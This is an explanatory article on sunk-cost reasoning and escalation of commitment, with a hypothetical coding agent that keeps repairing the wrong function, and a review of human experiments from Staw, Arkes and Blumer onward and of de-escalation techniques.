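# Sunk-cost reasoning and persistence with failing plans in language-model agents

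## Sunk costs, escalation of commitment and language-model agents

A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that cannot be recovered. Economics textbooks teach that sunk costs should not affect later decisions, but psychologists have collected evidence for half a century that they do. A language-model agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again. These agents also often continue with a plan well after the results have shown that it cannot work, though it is much less clear that they do so because of sunk costs, as people do.

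In a hypothetical but ordinary run, a user asks a coding agent to repair an invoicing program that fails one test because a total is a few cents too high. The agent reads the code, decides that the rounding function is at fault, and edits it. The test still fails with the same total, as it does after several more edits. At step 11, the agent removes the rounding entirely and reruns the test. The total does not change, so the error must be elsewhere. The agent nevertheless restores the function and keeps editing it until it reaches its limit of 40 steps. The actual error is a single line in another file that sets an outdated tax rate.

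The sunk costs in this run are the computing time and the user's waiting time spent on the steps already taken. The agent could still use what it learned about the code on another plan, so that knowledge is not sunk in the same way.

The sunk-cost effect is a greater willingness to continue because of what has already been invested, not because of the prospects. Arkes and Blumer, the psychologists whose 1985 paper made the effect widely known, held that "sunk costs are irrelevant to current decisions". The philosopher Ryan Doody defines the behaviour more exactly in *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy* (2020). People honour sunk costs if they choose one option over another but, holding all else fixed, would have chosen the other had they sunk nothing. In his example, someone with a $100 opera ticket would rather stay at home on the night, and would do so if the ticket had been a lucky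 find, but goes because of the $100. Holding all else fixed excludes someone who uses a ticket but would stay at home without one only because a seat at the door costs $1,000, since they would still have to pay that price.

Escalation of commitment, a broader term, means continuing or increasing investment in a course of action after negative feedback about it. Staw's 1976 experiments started this line of research. In *Escalation Of Commitment In MIS Projects*, a review of work on failing computing projects, Desai and Chulkov (2009) define the term without reference to motive. By that definition, the invoice agent escalates from its second edit onwards, even though that edit was sensible.

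Over-persistence, by contrast, does imply a mistake, because the agent continues after the available evidence shows that continuing is not worthwhile. In the invoice run, it begins at step 12. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of coding agents at an impasse, contrasts over-persistence with premature stopping, in which an agent hands a task back before making reasonable attempts, for instance after an error that a single retry would have cleared.

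An agent can persist too long without weighing what it has spent. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that after small language models made a faulty tool call and received the error message, they became more likely to write the same call. They reproduced it exactly in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure. Most of the increase came from the call's wording now being in the model's context, which is unlike a person's reluctance to waste a ticket they have paid for. Conversely, an agent might favour a plan because of past effort when that plan is also the best one available, in which case the sunk-cost effect does no harm.

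### How past effort reaches the next choice

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) describes this loop in detail for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies its tools, history and limits. The scaffold assembles a prompt containing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that prints a file. If the model requests a tool call, the scaffold runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

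The cycle repeats until the model writes a closing message or the agent uses up its budget, which is the number of steps, tokens (the small units in which models read and write text) or tool calls it may use. Nothing in the basic loop checks whether the work is still worth doing, so a run ends early only if the model stops it.

Each request in Codex is stateless, so the scaffold sends the whole conversation every time, and each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. At step 30 of the invoice run, the model therefore has the earlier 29 steps only as text. Unless the agent also keeps files or a memory, its past effort can affect its next choice only through that text, whereas a person's past effort can also have an effect through tiredness, embarrassment, or a boss who remembers who proposed the plan.

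Many agents keep records of past effort. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so scaffolds compact long histories into summaries. In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, the summary preserves design decisions and unresolved bugs and drops redundant tool outputs. Agents also write notes for themselves. Anthropic describes a Claude agent that, while playing a Pokémon game, noted that it had spent the last 1,234 steps training in one place and listed the levels gained so far. A note like that preserves a tally of effort however many times the history is summarized, even if the reasons for the effort are lost. The half-edited code in an agent's working folder is also a record of past effort.

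Researchers can come close to Doody's counterfactual by shortening an agent's history, rewriting it or attributing it to someone else, whereas they cannot erase a manager's memory of last year's spending. However, the lines that record the agent's effort also record its results, so a researcher who deletes three failed edits also deletes the evidence that those edits fail.

### When continuing is the right choice

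Whether an agent should continue depends on what lies ahead. Let *p* be the chance that the present plan succeeds from here, *V* the value of success and *C* the remaining cost. Let *q*, *W* and *D* be the same quantities for the best alternative. Continuing is right if

*pV* − *C* > *qW* − *D*.

Stopping is one of the alternatives. In the simplest case its value is zero, but it can be higher, for example if a user who learns early that the agent is stuck can fix the problem in a minute.

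If the agent has already spent an amount *S*, continuing yields *pV* − *C* − *S* over the whole run and the alternative yields *qW* − *D* − *S*. *S* appears in both totals, so it cancels from the comparison whatever its size. Baliga and Ely (2011), in *Mnemonomics*, use the same reasoning as the benchmark for their model of investment. An investor pays *c*₁ to start a project worth *X* and later learns the cost *c*₂ of finishing it. Finishing yields *X* − *c*₁ − *c*₂ and abandoning yields −*c*₁, so the investor should finish whenever *c*₂ is no greater than *X*, regardless of *c*₁.

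The cancellation also means that bad news is not always a reason to stop. Northcraft and Wolf (1984), in *Dollars, Sense, and Sunk Costs*, built a model of resource decisions around the expected return on a project's future costs. Suppose a repair costs $10 in all and is expected to return $12, but after $8 has been spent, it turns out that the finished repair will be worth only $5. The repair loses money as a whole, but spending the last $2 still brings in $5, so abandoning it would be a mistake.

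Past failures do matter, because they are evidence about *p*. Suppose an approach has a 60% chance of being workable. Each try succeeds half the time if the approach is workable and always fails if it isn't. The probability that the approach is workable and fails three times in a row is 0.6 × 0.5³ = 0.075. The probability that it is unworkable, and so fails all three times, is 0.4. After three failures, the chance that the approach is workable is therefore 0.075/(0.075 + 0.4), or about 16%. The chance that the next try succeeds is half that, about 8%.

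| Failures so far | Chance that the approach is workable | Chance that the next try succeeds | Most a next try may cost, if success is worth $100 and stopping nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | $30.00 |
| 1 | 43% | 21% | $21.40 |
| 2 | 27% | 14% | $13.60 |
| 3 | 16% | 8% | $7.90 |
| 4 | 9% | 4% | $4.30 |

A fourth try is therefore worth making at any price below about $7.90. The option of a fifth try at the same price does not raise that limit, because the odds fall with each failure. At $5 a try, the agent should make up to four tries. This assumes that the only alternative is to give up. If the agent could switch to a second approach that is independent of the first and was equally promising at the outset, its first try would have a 30% chance of success, compared with 21% for the old approach after one failure. At equal prices, only a cost of switching could justify trying the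 old approach again.

The calculation does not include what the agent spent on the three failures. An agent that received the same three results from a colleague, without spending anything, should also arrive at 16%.

Failures can also raise the odds that the next attempt will succeed. If a bug is equally likely to be in any of ten files and each check is conclusive, the first check has a one-in-ten chance of finding it, and after nine clean files the tenth check is certain to find it. In *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) include this kind of information among the reasons people may rationally take past spending into account. An earlier version of their paper uses the hazard, which is the chance that the next bit of investment completes the project given that the earlier investment did not. The size of the past investment is uninformative about the future only if the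 hazard is exactly constant, as in throwing a die until a six comes up. Growing attachment to a plan as spending rises is therefore not enough to show that an agent is making an error. The invoice run is simpler because the result at step 11 brought the chance of success to roughly zero.

### When honouring a sunk cost is reasonable

The essayist Gwern, in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, accepts that sunk costs cancel out in the simple model but doubts that real decisions fit it. He thinks sunk costs probably do cause trouble in large organisations, but he finds little evidence that they seriously harm individuals, and he explains many apparent cases by learning, switching costs or thoughtlessness. Economists also have a literature on "rational escalation". Desai and Chulkov report that as many as 40% of information-systems projects show some escalation, and they find it hard to believe that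 so many are errors of judgement. This is weak support, since errors can be common. The specific mechanisms proposed for rational escalation give stronger support, but some apply to language-model agents much more than others.

Reputation is the explanation of human escalation that applies least well to language-model agents, because they have no future employers to impress. Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut (1989), in *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect*, model a manager who chooses between two projects, one of which suits the circumstances. Talented managers tend to see which one before they start, and less talented managers tend to find out only afterwards. Future employers therefore take a midway switch as a sign that the manager lacked foresight, and they offer a lower wage. Under some conditions the manager stays with the wrong project even though the gain from switching would exceed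 its cost. If everyone can see the manager's information, the manager always switches. In this account escalation is rational for the manager and bad for the firm. If training happened to reward looking competent, Kanodia and colleagues' model might help explain an agent's persistence, but that would not justify the persistence to the user paying for the work.

Doody defends a more personal version. He argues that social creatures have good reason to want a flattering and believable story about themselves, and that carrying on can hide that their choices, taken together, turned out worse than others would have. He anticipates the reply that this changes the subject, since a large payment for poking oneself in the eye does not make eye-poking rational in general. His defence in effect adds the value of the story to *V* and leaves the cancellation intact. That addition is hard to justify for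 an agent, because the reader of its record is usually a user who needs to know that the plan failed.

The argument from memory deserves more attention because compaction removes information from an agent's context. In the model of Baliga and Ely, an investor remembers a project's initial cost but has forgotten what the project was worth. A high initial cost is then evidence of a good forecast, since the investor would not otherwise have paid it. In their experiment, participants who could see all the figures were *less* inclined to finish projects with a high initial cost, but those who had to rely on memory were roughly 20–30% more likely to finish when the initial cost was large. An agent whose notes record a long effort but not the reasons for it might therefore give the effort some weight. This inference depends, however, on the agent having compared the expected effort with the plan's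 value before starting. If the agent merely kept going because nothing in the loop made it stop, a long effort is very weak evidence of the plan's merits. The argument does not apply to an agent whose full history is in the prompt, as in the invoice run.

Learning can also justify finishing what one has started. Gwern imagines a not very intelligent program that overrates every new project and always picks the option with the highest estimated value. It avoids the sunk-cost fallacy but never finishes anything. An agent that drops each approach at the first error has the same problem, and some resistance to switching would help it. But the lessons of a completed failure are useful only if they inform later decisions, and many runs end without saving a memory.

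Closeness to completion is the easiest case because it lowers the remaining cost *C*, so it needs no exception to the rule. In the experiments in Garland and Conlon's *Too Close to Quit* (1998), people were more likely to keep investing the closer a project was to completion, even when they received no information about sunk costs. Money spent and work completed normally rise together, so an observer can easily mistake a response to one for a response to the other. Gwern retells a study of mice by Maestripieri and Alleva that separates past investment from future return. Some mothers had raised eight pups for eight days and then lost four shortly before an intruder arrived. They defended their litters no more fiercely than mothers who had raised only four all along, while mothers who still had eight defended theirs more. The mice responded to the number of pups they still had, not to the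 care they had already given. Closeness to completion justifies further steps by an agent only if the agent is actually close. After step 11, further edits to the rounding function could not bring the invoice repair any closer to completion.

Switching to a new approach may mean reading other files, undoing edits and paying again for computation. Bolin explains that the provider reuses earlier computation as long as the beginning of the prompt stays identical, and that changing the model or its tools partway through a conversation breaks the match. The extra work and expense of switching belong in *D*. They are limited, though, so they might justify one or two more tries at the current approach but hardly twenty-nine. A long history also makes it more expensive to continue, because every further step sends all of it to the model again.

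A shrinking budget has a similar effect. With three steps left, an agent cannot complete a new approach that needs ten, so continuing with the old one may be its best remaining choice, even if it is unlikely to succeed. McAfee and colleagues list financial and time constraints among the rational grounds for persisting. Late in a run, an agent that rationally persists because few steps remain can look exactly like one that persists because it has already used many.

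Desai and Chulkov describe two further reasons to continue a project despite bad news. First, while the project's prospects are uncertain, continuing may reveal information that improves a later decision. Second, if one can try several technologies in turn and keep only the best, it can be better to explore the risky, high-reward one before settling for the safe one. A coding agent that saves a working version and then attempts an ambitious rewrite is in this second situation. The argument applies to steps that could teach the agent something, but not to repeating the same call under the same conditions.

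When no evidence favours either of two approaches, consistency can be a weaker reason to keep to the one already chosen. Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie, whose paper the business school IESE summarises, propose that this is reasonable for people with incomplete preferences. On the same principle, an agent could keep to one of two untested repairs, rather than switch aimlessly between them, until a test result favours one.

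Apart from Doody's, most of these defences are compatible with the rule about sunk costs. They show that the past can change the chance of success or the costs ahead, and that an observer who ignores this will see fallacies where there are none. Gwern's closing suggestion, perhaps the most relevant to agents, is that people fail to think about a project's value at all, rather than overvaluing it because of what they put into it.

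### What the evidence has to settle

Testing whether past effort itself changes an agent's choice requires cases that differ only in that effort. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) gave one model, gpt-oss-120B, the same written choice with and without a sentence about prior investment, and found no sunk-cost effect. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) gave search agents ready-made records of dead-end work and compared them with agents given neutral records. Its matched comparisons suggest that dead-end work can reduce strategy switching (moving to a different approach) by more than the length of the record explains. The two findings need not conflict, because reading about someone's investment in a short story differs from continuing from one's own long record of tool calls.

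A long failed run shows that an agent escalated its commitment, but not that continuing was a mistake. To call it over-persistence, we need to know what evidence the agent had at each step and what else it could have done. *Knowing When to Stop* addresses this by inserting blockers into otherwise solvable software tasks and scoring each trajectory (the full record of a run) against the evidence the agent had collected.

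Which remedy might work depends on why the agent persists with a failing plan. A clearer error message may help an agent that misread the error, but it will do little for an agent that repeats a failed call because the call's wording is in its context to copy.

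## Why people stay with failing plans

Much of the research on escalation builds on a written exercise in Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), in which 240 business students played an executive allocating money in a declining company. Researchers have since given the same exercise to a language model.

### Staw's investment task

The company makes appliances, and its market share, sales and earnings are falling. Its directors add $10 million to the research and development budget, all of which must go to one of two divisions, Consumer Products or Industrial Products. The student sees ten years of sales and profit figures for each division, chooses one and writes a brief justification. The story then jumps ahead five years. The student sees how both divisions have done and divides another $20 million between them in any proportion.

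Staw varied how the first investment turned out and whether the student was responsible for it. In one version, the division that received the $10 million returned to profit while the other lost even more money. In the other version, the chosen division did badly and the other recovered. The results did not depend on which division the student had picked, so students who received bad news had not chosen any worse than the rest. About half the students made the first choice themselves, while the others read that someone else had made it. Together, the two variations produced four groups.

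*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993), which draws on Staw's own case materials, gives figures for the 119 students who had made the first choice. After bad results, they put 64.8% of the $20 million, or about $13 million, back into the division they had chosen. After good results, they put in 46.0%, or $9.2 million. The gap was smaller among students who had not made the first choice, and they gave a failing division much less than those who had. Staw attributed this pattern to self-justification, in which people who feel responsible for a bad decision invest more in it to show themselves and others that it was sound.

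Staw's task tests whether responsibility and bad news increase investment. It can't show whether a larger sunk cost does, because all four groups started from the same $10 million.

The two percentages reflect both attachment to one's own choice and a preference for the weaker division. After good results, students gave 54.0% of the money to the other division, which was making losses. Both groups therefore gave more to the weaker division, perhaps because they thought it needed the money more. Having chosen that division raised its share from 54.0% to 64.8%, a difference of about 11 percentage points rather than the 19 between the published figures.

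It is also unclear whether the extra money was a mistake. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the students could have justified backing either division, because the students had no way to estimate the return on either investment. Research spending may take more than five years to pay off. In one of Armstrong and colleagues' versions of the task, 61% of participants said more information would have been desirable.

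Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Several teams found escalation in other settings, including personnel decisions. But Armstrong and colleagues report that the 96 people to whom Singer and Singer gave the version with responsibility and bad results reinvested an average of 46%, compared with 64.8% in the original study. Armstrong and colleagues also made seven comparisons of their own, using advertising and product design, with 365 participants in all. In five, people reinvested less after bad results than after good ones. In the other two, they reinvested more after bad results, as Staw had found, but the differences were not statistically significant.

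The change of subject might explain those failures, since people expect advertising to work quickly or not at all. It cannot explain the result in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021), because Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers gave their 365 participants a Polish translation of Staw's original text. Participants gave more money to whichever division was doing better, and the researchers found no escalation. But they had left out the written justification, which may be what makes people feel that the choice is theirs. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists this attempt as failed and another, from 2022, as mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found partial support for Staw. The effect of responsibility may well be real,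 but it is too unreliable for one failed replication, in people or in a model, to mean much.

### Experiments that vary the amount spent

In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Arkes and Blumer experimentally varied how much people spent. Their best-known experiment was at the ticket window of a university theatre, where the first 60 people to ask for a season ticket paid the normal $15, $13 or $8, in a random order set beforehand. The seller described the discounts as a promotion. Everyone had asked for a ticket before learning of any discount, so the three groups should have been equally keen on the theatre, whereas in ordinary sales data people who pay more may simply be keener. The researchers excluded six people who were buying as couples and counted the other 54 people's colour-coded ticket stubs after each performance.

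Over the first five plays, people who paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 for those with the $2 discount and 3.29 for those with the $7 discount. Over the last five plays, the averages were 2.28, 1.84 and 2.18, and did not differ significantly.

The experiment is valuable because it tracked what people did over months after spending their own money, but the statistical evidence is fairly weak. Price had no significant effect in the analysis of the whole season. The finding comes from comparing groups of fewer than 20 people over the first half, using one-tailed tests, which check for a difference only in the predicted direction. The size of the discount did not seem to matter, since $7 off reduced attendance no more than $2 off.

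Arkes and Blumer's other experiments were questionnaires. In one, respondents imagined being president of an airline company that had put $10 million into a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90% complete, a rival began selling a plane that was also invisible to radar, and was faster and far more economical. Of 48 respondents, 41 (85%) said they would spend the last 10% of the funds to finish the plane. A second group read that the company had spent nothing and that an employee proposed using the last $1 million of research funds to build such a plane, with the rival's plane already on the market. Only 10 of 60 (17%) agreed.

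This is a large difference, but the two stories differ in more than the money already spent. In the first, $1 million completes a $10 million plane, while in the second it pays for an entire plane, which respondents might expect to be inferior. Arkes and Blumer saw this problem and raised the price in the second story to $10 million, and again 10 of 60 agreed. The planes were then comparable, but the second group had to spend ten times as much to get one. Neither comparison holds both the remaining cost and the value of the finished plane constant, as a clean test of sunk cost requires.

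Respondents with a prior investment also gave the plane a higher chance of financial success, 41% compared with 34% in the group without one. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether this optimism led people to continue or the decision to continue made them optimistic.

In another question, respondents imagined they had bought a $100 ski trip and then a $50 trip for the same weekend. They expected to enjoy the $50 trip more, but 33 of 61 (54%) chose the $100 one. Arkes and Blumer attribute this to the larger sunk cost. They later asked other people to choose between the same two trips as a free prize, again stating that they would prefer the cheaper one, and 44 of 86 (51%) still chose the $100 trip. Since the prizewinners had paid nothing, many people in both groups may have taken the higher price as a sign of a better trip, despite what the question said about their preferences.

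### Five explanations

The main explanations of escalation disagree about what would make a person stop.

| Explanation | Why the person continues | What should weaken persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Self-justification | Stopping would mean admitting that an earlier choice was wrong | Someone else made the choice |
| Prospect theory | A further loss hurts less to someone who is already behind | The person treats the earlier loss as settled |
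| Avoidance of waste | Stopping would make the earlier spending look wasted | The earlier spending was smaller, or is useful elsewhere |
| Closeness to completion | Little work remains | The same spending has produced less progress |
| Career incentives | An employer would take a reversal as a sign of poor judgement | Nobody who affects the person's career can see the decision |

Arkes and Blumer tested the role of responsibility by rewriting the plane question in the third person, so that respondents advised an airline called Acme instead of imagining they were the president of one. When Acme had already invested in the plane, 37 of 58 respondents (64%) said it should finish the project, compared with 85% in the original version, which fits self-justification. But when Acme had not yet invested, only 2 of 37 (5%) wanted it to build the plane. Prior investment therefore raised support by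 58 percentage points, compared with 69 in the original version, so most of the effect remained among people who had no decision of their own to defend.

According to prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 account of how people value risky prospects, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. Arkes and Blumer take its application to sunk costs from the economist Richard Thaler, who used the example of a football game in a snowstorm. Suppose that a loss of *x* dollars hurts by √*x* units, and that sitting in the snow is as unpleasant as losing $9, so it hurts by √9 = 3 units. If enjoying the game is also worth 3 units, someone with a free ticket does not mind whether they go.

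Now suppose that the ticket cost $16. If the buyer stays at home, the $16 loss hurts by 4 units. Going adds the discomfort to the same account, for a total loss of $25, which hurts by 5 units. Enjoying the game reduces the pain to 2 units, so the buyer goes. The snow is as unpleasant as before, but it adds only one unit of pain because the buyer already feels the loss of the $16. If the buyer had written off the $16 before seeing the snow, the calculation would be the same as for the free ticket. Prospect theory differs from self-justification in predicting that persistence depends on whether the loss still feels open. Under prospect theory, there is no reason to expect a manager who inherited a loss to act differently from one who caused it, provided that both feel the loss.

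Under prospect theory, people are also especially averse to sure losses. Abandoning the plane makes the loss of $10 million certain, while finishing it leaves a small chance of recovering the money. Arkes and Blumer mention a similar pattern at racetracks, where bets on long shots are most popular in the last race of the day, when many bettors have already lost money.

Arkes and Blumer think people persist mainly because they want to avoid appearing wasteful. Politicians publicly cite waste as a reason to continue projects. In 1981 Senator Sasser defended an unfinished canal project by saying that ending it would be "a serious waste of funds already invested". Arkes and Blumer acknowledge that he may have had other motives, but he evidently expected the argument to persuade people.

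To test the explanation, they asked respondents to imagine that they had bought one TV dinner for $3 and an identical one for $5, had heated both before a guest cancelled, and could eat only one. Neither choice would leave them better off. Of 89 people, 66 (about three-quarters) had no preference, 21 would eat the $5 dinner and only 2 would eat the $3 one. This suggests that some people, though not most, dislike throwing away the more expensive item.

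A better test involved a printing company that has just spent $200,000 on new equipment. A bankrupt competitor then offers it a superior printing press for $10,000. When the company had spent the $200,000 on delivery trucks, 49 of 64 respondents (77%) said they would buy the competitor's press. When it had spent the money on a press of its own, only 43 of 81 (53%) would, although the improvement in speed and running costs was proportionally the same. The sunk cost is $200,000 in both cases, so its size cannot explain the difference. The cases differ in whether the new purchase makes the old one look like a waste. Here the dislike of waste makes people refuse to spend more, even on a good offer, to protect an earlier purchase, which we would not expect if people always chased their losses.

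The plane question cannot separate the effect of being close to completion from that of past spending, since the project with the large sunk cost is also 90% finished. Garland and Conlon, among others, argue that studies have often confused the two effects. To tell them apart, researchers need to compare projects that have cost the same but progressed by different amounts, or the reverse.

Evidence on career incentives from real organisations suggests that monitoring affects whether people stay with failing plans. McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002), in *Banking on Commitment*, examined commercial lending decisions and found that closer monitoring reduced escalation of commitment overall. But some lenders avoided the extra scrutiny by not downgrading borrowers who had become riskier, and escalated their commitment to those borrowers.

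A person can have several of these motives at once. A manager who chose a project, has lost money on it, hates waste and fears missing a promotion has four reasons to continue. An observer who knows only that the project continued cannot tell which of them mattered.

### Other people's sunk costs

Sunk costs can affect people's choices even when someone else has borne them. Olivola (2018) found this in the eight experiments of *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect*, in which a total of 6,076 participants responded to a range of scenarios where the cost had fallen on someone other than the decision-maker. We would not expect this effect if people honoured sunk costs to justify their own decisions.

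APS's *How Other People's Investments Can Elicit the Sunk-Cost Fallacy* describes one scenario about how likely participants were to keep eating a cake that they, a friend, an acquaintance from work or a stranger had bought. The sunk-cost effect appeared whether the participant or someone else had bought the cake, and how close the participant was to the buyer made no obvious difference. Across the experiments, it also did not matter whether the person who had borne the cost could see what the decision-maker did, which counts against the idea that people persist out of politeness.

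This is a serious problem for self-justification as a general theory of the sunk-cost effect. Someone who eats a stranger's cake has no earlier decision to defend, so the effect cannot require responsibility, though responsibility may strengthen it. Staw held the amount spent constant and varied who was responsible, whereas Olivola showed that spending matters even when the decision-maker is not responsible. Both findings could be true, in which case self-justification would explain only the extra persistence of people who made the original choice. Researchers have had the most trouble reproducing this extra persistence.

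Olivola's experiments are only weak evidence against the idea that managers stay with failing plans to protect their reputation and careers. The observer in his scenarios is the person who paid, not an employer who decides on promotions.

*Evidence for an Interpersonal Sunk Cost Effect in the absence of Waste* also challenges the explanation that people persist because they want to avoid waste. That explanation seemed to fit his findings well, since people can dislike waste whoever has paid. The paper's four preregistered experiments, with 1,481 participants, included scenarios in which stopping the plan would not waste the earlier investment, because the investment could serve a new goal. Another person's effort still made participants more likely to continue. If this result holds up, some people persist because someone has made an effort, and not only because that effort might be wasted.

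### How strong the effects are

Researchers have proposed many causes of escalation besides sunk costs, so evidence of escalation is not by itself evidence of a sunk-cost effect. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis of more than 35 years of research on these causes, combined the statistical results of many studies and compared how well the rival theories explain escalation.

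*On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) had a narrower aim and included only studies that deliberately varied how much money was already spent. The abstract reports 98 effect sizes, although the main calculation uses 100. The paper distinguishes decisions to use something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, from decisions to continue a project that needs further investment, such as the plane. An agent that keeps working on a failing plan faces the second kind of decision.

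The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.63). If responses follow a bell curve, a typical person with a high sunk cost is more inclined to continue than about 69% of people with a low one or none. The effect was 0.58 for decisions to use something and 0.44 for decisions to continue a project, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The results behind these averages vary far more between studies than chance would produce. The average for projects is also a less reliable measure of sunk cost alone. Roth and colleagues warn that studies of projects in particular often report a net effect that may include other influences, and closeness to completion is an obvious candidate. The averages may also be too high because researchers publish null results less often. Roth and colleagues calculate that it would take 148 unreported null results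 to bring the average down to 0.2. Publication bias is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but a smaller number of missing studies could still have inflated it.

Time affects the two types of decision differently. People who have paid for something feel less pressure to use it as time passes, which fits the theatre experiment, where the price no longer mattered in the second half of the season. In projects, by contrast, the effect was stronger when more time separated the first investment from the later decision. Roth and colleagues suggest that time spent on a project acts as a further investment in it. Most projects also keep receiving money as time passes, so the effects of time and money are difficult to separate.

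Knowing some economics did not reliably help in either type of decision. Arkes and Blumer had earlier given their ski question to 61 students in an economics course that had covered sunk costs, and 20 chose the $100 trip, about the same proportion as among psychology students who had never studied economics. In decisions to use something already paid for, older people showed a smaller sunk-cost effect than younger people, which matters because many of the studies rely on students.

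### Imagined decisions and real ones

Most of the studies in Roth and colleagues' analysis ask people to imagine a situation and make one decision about it. Researchers can change one sentence and hold the rest constant, which is almost impossible in a company, and they can give the same text to thousands of people or to a language model. But the participants lose nothing if they answer badly, and a short scenario makes the past spending obvious while leaving out most of what a real manager would know.

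People do not always act as they say they would. Białek and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral that gave the same participants both hypothetical scenarios and a task in which they actually invested. The participants showed the usual sunk-cost effect in the scenarios and the reverse effect in the task. Roth and colleagues describe a computer game in which players paid to sail to islands and then decided how long to dig for treasure. Most players ignored the cost of the voyage. In a large field experiment in Zambia, households that had paid more for a water-purification product did not use it more.

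The sunk-cost effect also appears outside imagined scenarios. In Roth and colleagues' analysis of projects, the few studies that did not rely on such scenarios found larger effects than those that did. However, *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* calls the evidence on behaviour "limited and inconsistent", in contrast to the well-documented results from surveys.

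A single decision also reveals little about persistence over time. Staw's students learned once that their division had done badly, allocated money once, and had no chance to see that investment fail and reconsider. The few longer studies had conflicting results. Armstrong and colleagues cite two in which people escalated at first but stopped escalating after repeated bad news, but in a 1977 experiment by Staw and Fox, participants invested more in the third round than in the second. The situation of an agent that repeats a failing repair thirty times is much closer to these longer experiments than to the one-off choices in most of the literature.

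## What makes people stop

De-escalation means reducing or ending commitment to a failing course of action. A remedy can work without reversing whatever caused the escalation. Moser, Wolff and Soucek, in *Process Accountability, Information Search, Time*, compare this to phenylketonuria, a genetic disorder that a special diet relieves even though diet does not cause it. Similarly, a manager who clings to a project out of pride may stop because a rule forbids further spending, even if the pride remains.

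MIT Sloan Management Review's *Cutting Your Losses* counts both redirecting and abandoning a project as de-escalation. Most experiments measure only how much people invest in the failing option after bad news, or whether they continue with it at all. Researchers treat a remedy as successful if people invest less or fewer of them continue, even though some who stop may be wrong to.

### Six techniques compared

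*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several techniques for making people more responsive to evidence that a project is failing. *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment* (Pala, Vriens and Vennix) describes six of them. Two aimed at more accurate decisions. In one, people outlined the advantages and disadvantages of each option before deciding. In the other, they set minimum targets and accepted that missing them would mean changing policy. A third technique reduced people's worries about justifying themselves.

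In the other three techniques, the experimenters told people that their decisions were a reliable sign of their ability, that they would be evaluated on how well they made the decision, or that they would be evaluated on how well their first investment turned out. These techniques could reduce or increase persistence, since they might make people more careful or more anxious to defend their first decision.

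Three of the six interventions reduced investment after bad news: making a bad outcome less threatening, setting minimum targets, and judging people on their decision process. Judging people on the outcome increased investment. This fits self-justification, because people judged on the outcome can still hope to rescue their first investment by adding to it, while people judged on the process can get credit for a well-reasoned exit.

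Listing pros and cons did not help, though it is probably the most commonly recommended of the six methods. Simonson and Staw suggested that people may need someone to point them to the right elements of a decision, because general instructions are not enough. A person who wants to continue can easily list many advantages. A minimum target is harder to argue with because it specifies in advance which result would count against the plan. Pala and colleagues report that devil's advocacy, in which someone is assigned to argue against the plan, was also disappointing. Schwenk's 1988 experiments gave it only marginal support.

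The finding about process accountability has not held up well. *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to repeat it, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021. They followed the original materials and procedure as closely as they could and did not find the original effects. Nor did they find them in a second experiment with a larger sample and stronger instructions about accountability. Moser and colleagues argue that process accountability needs time to work and should have a stronger effect later in a project. That may be true, but it does not explain why a close copy of the original procedure failed. The replication tested only the two kinds of accountability, so it neither confirms nor refutes the findings on minimum targets and on reducing threat.

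### Executives and failing products

Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) worked with senior executives in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, a set of controlled experiments on new products that had failed after launch. The executives showed a strong bias towards continuing. The researchers then tested five decision aids, which Pala and colleagues list:

- drawing attention to the uncertainty and the possible bad outcomes
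- drawing attention to what else the money could do
- committing in advance to a stopping rule that someone else had set
- committing in advance to a stopping rule of the executive's own
- giving the decision to continue or stop to a new person, which the researchers called decoupling.

Better information did not reduce the bias much. Boulding and colleagues found compelling evidence that managers distorted the information they received, so that the launch looked more successful than it was. A manager who reads every report too favourably can misread a better one too. The two most effective aids, the rule set in advance by someone else and the new decision-maker, depend less on the original manager's reading of the results.

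The executives' own stopping rules helped little, which contradicts Simonson and Staw's result for minimum targets. Boulding and colleagues attribute this to how hard it is to define an accurate rule in a complex environment. At launch, a manager has to choose a sales figure or market share that will separate a slow start from a failure. A later version of their case lists four uncertainties behind that choice: how fast the market will grow, what share the company will win at first, how much of it the company will then lose, and how a competitor's new product will affect it. An optimistic manager may set the threshold so low that a failing product passes, or may set a reasonable one and later decide that conditions have changed.

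The rule that did help differed from the executives' own rules in two ways. Its author was not involved in the decision and had the information needed to write a good rule. The comparison does not show which difference mattered more. If it was the information, managers could write useful rules for themselves once they had it. If it was the author's independence, even an accurate rule might fail when the manager who wrote it could revise it.

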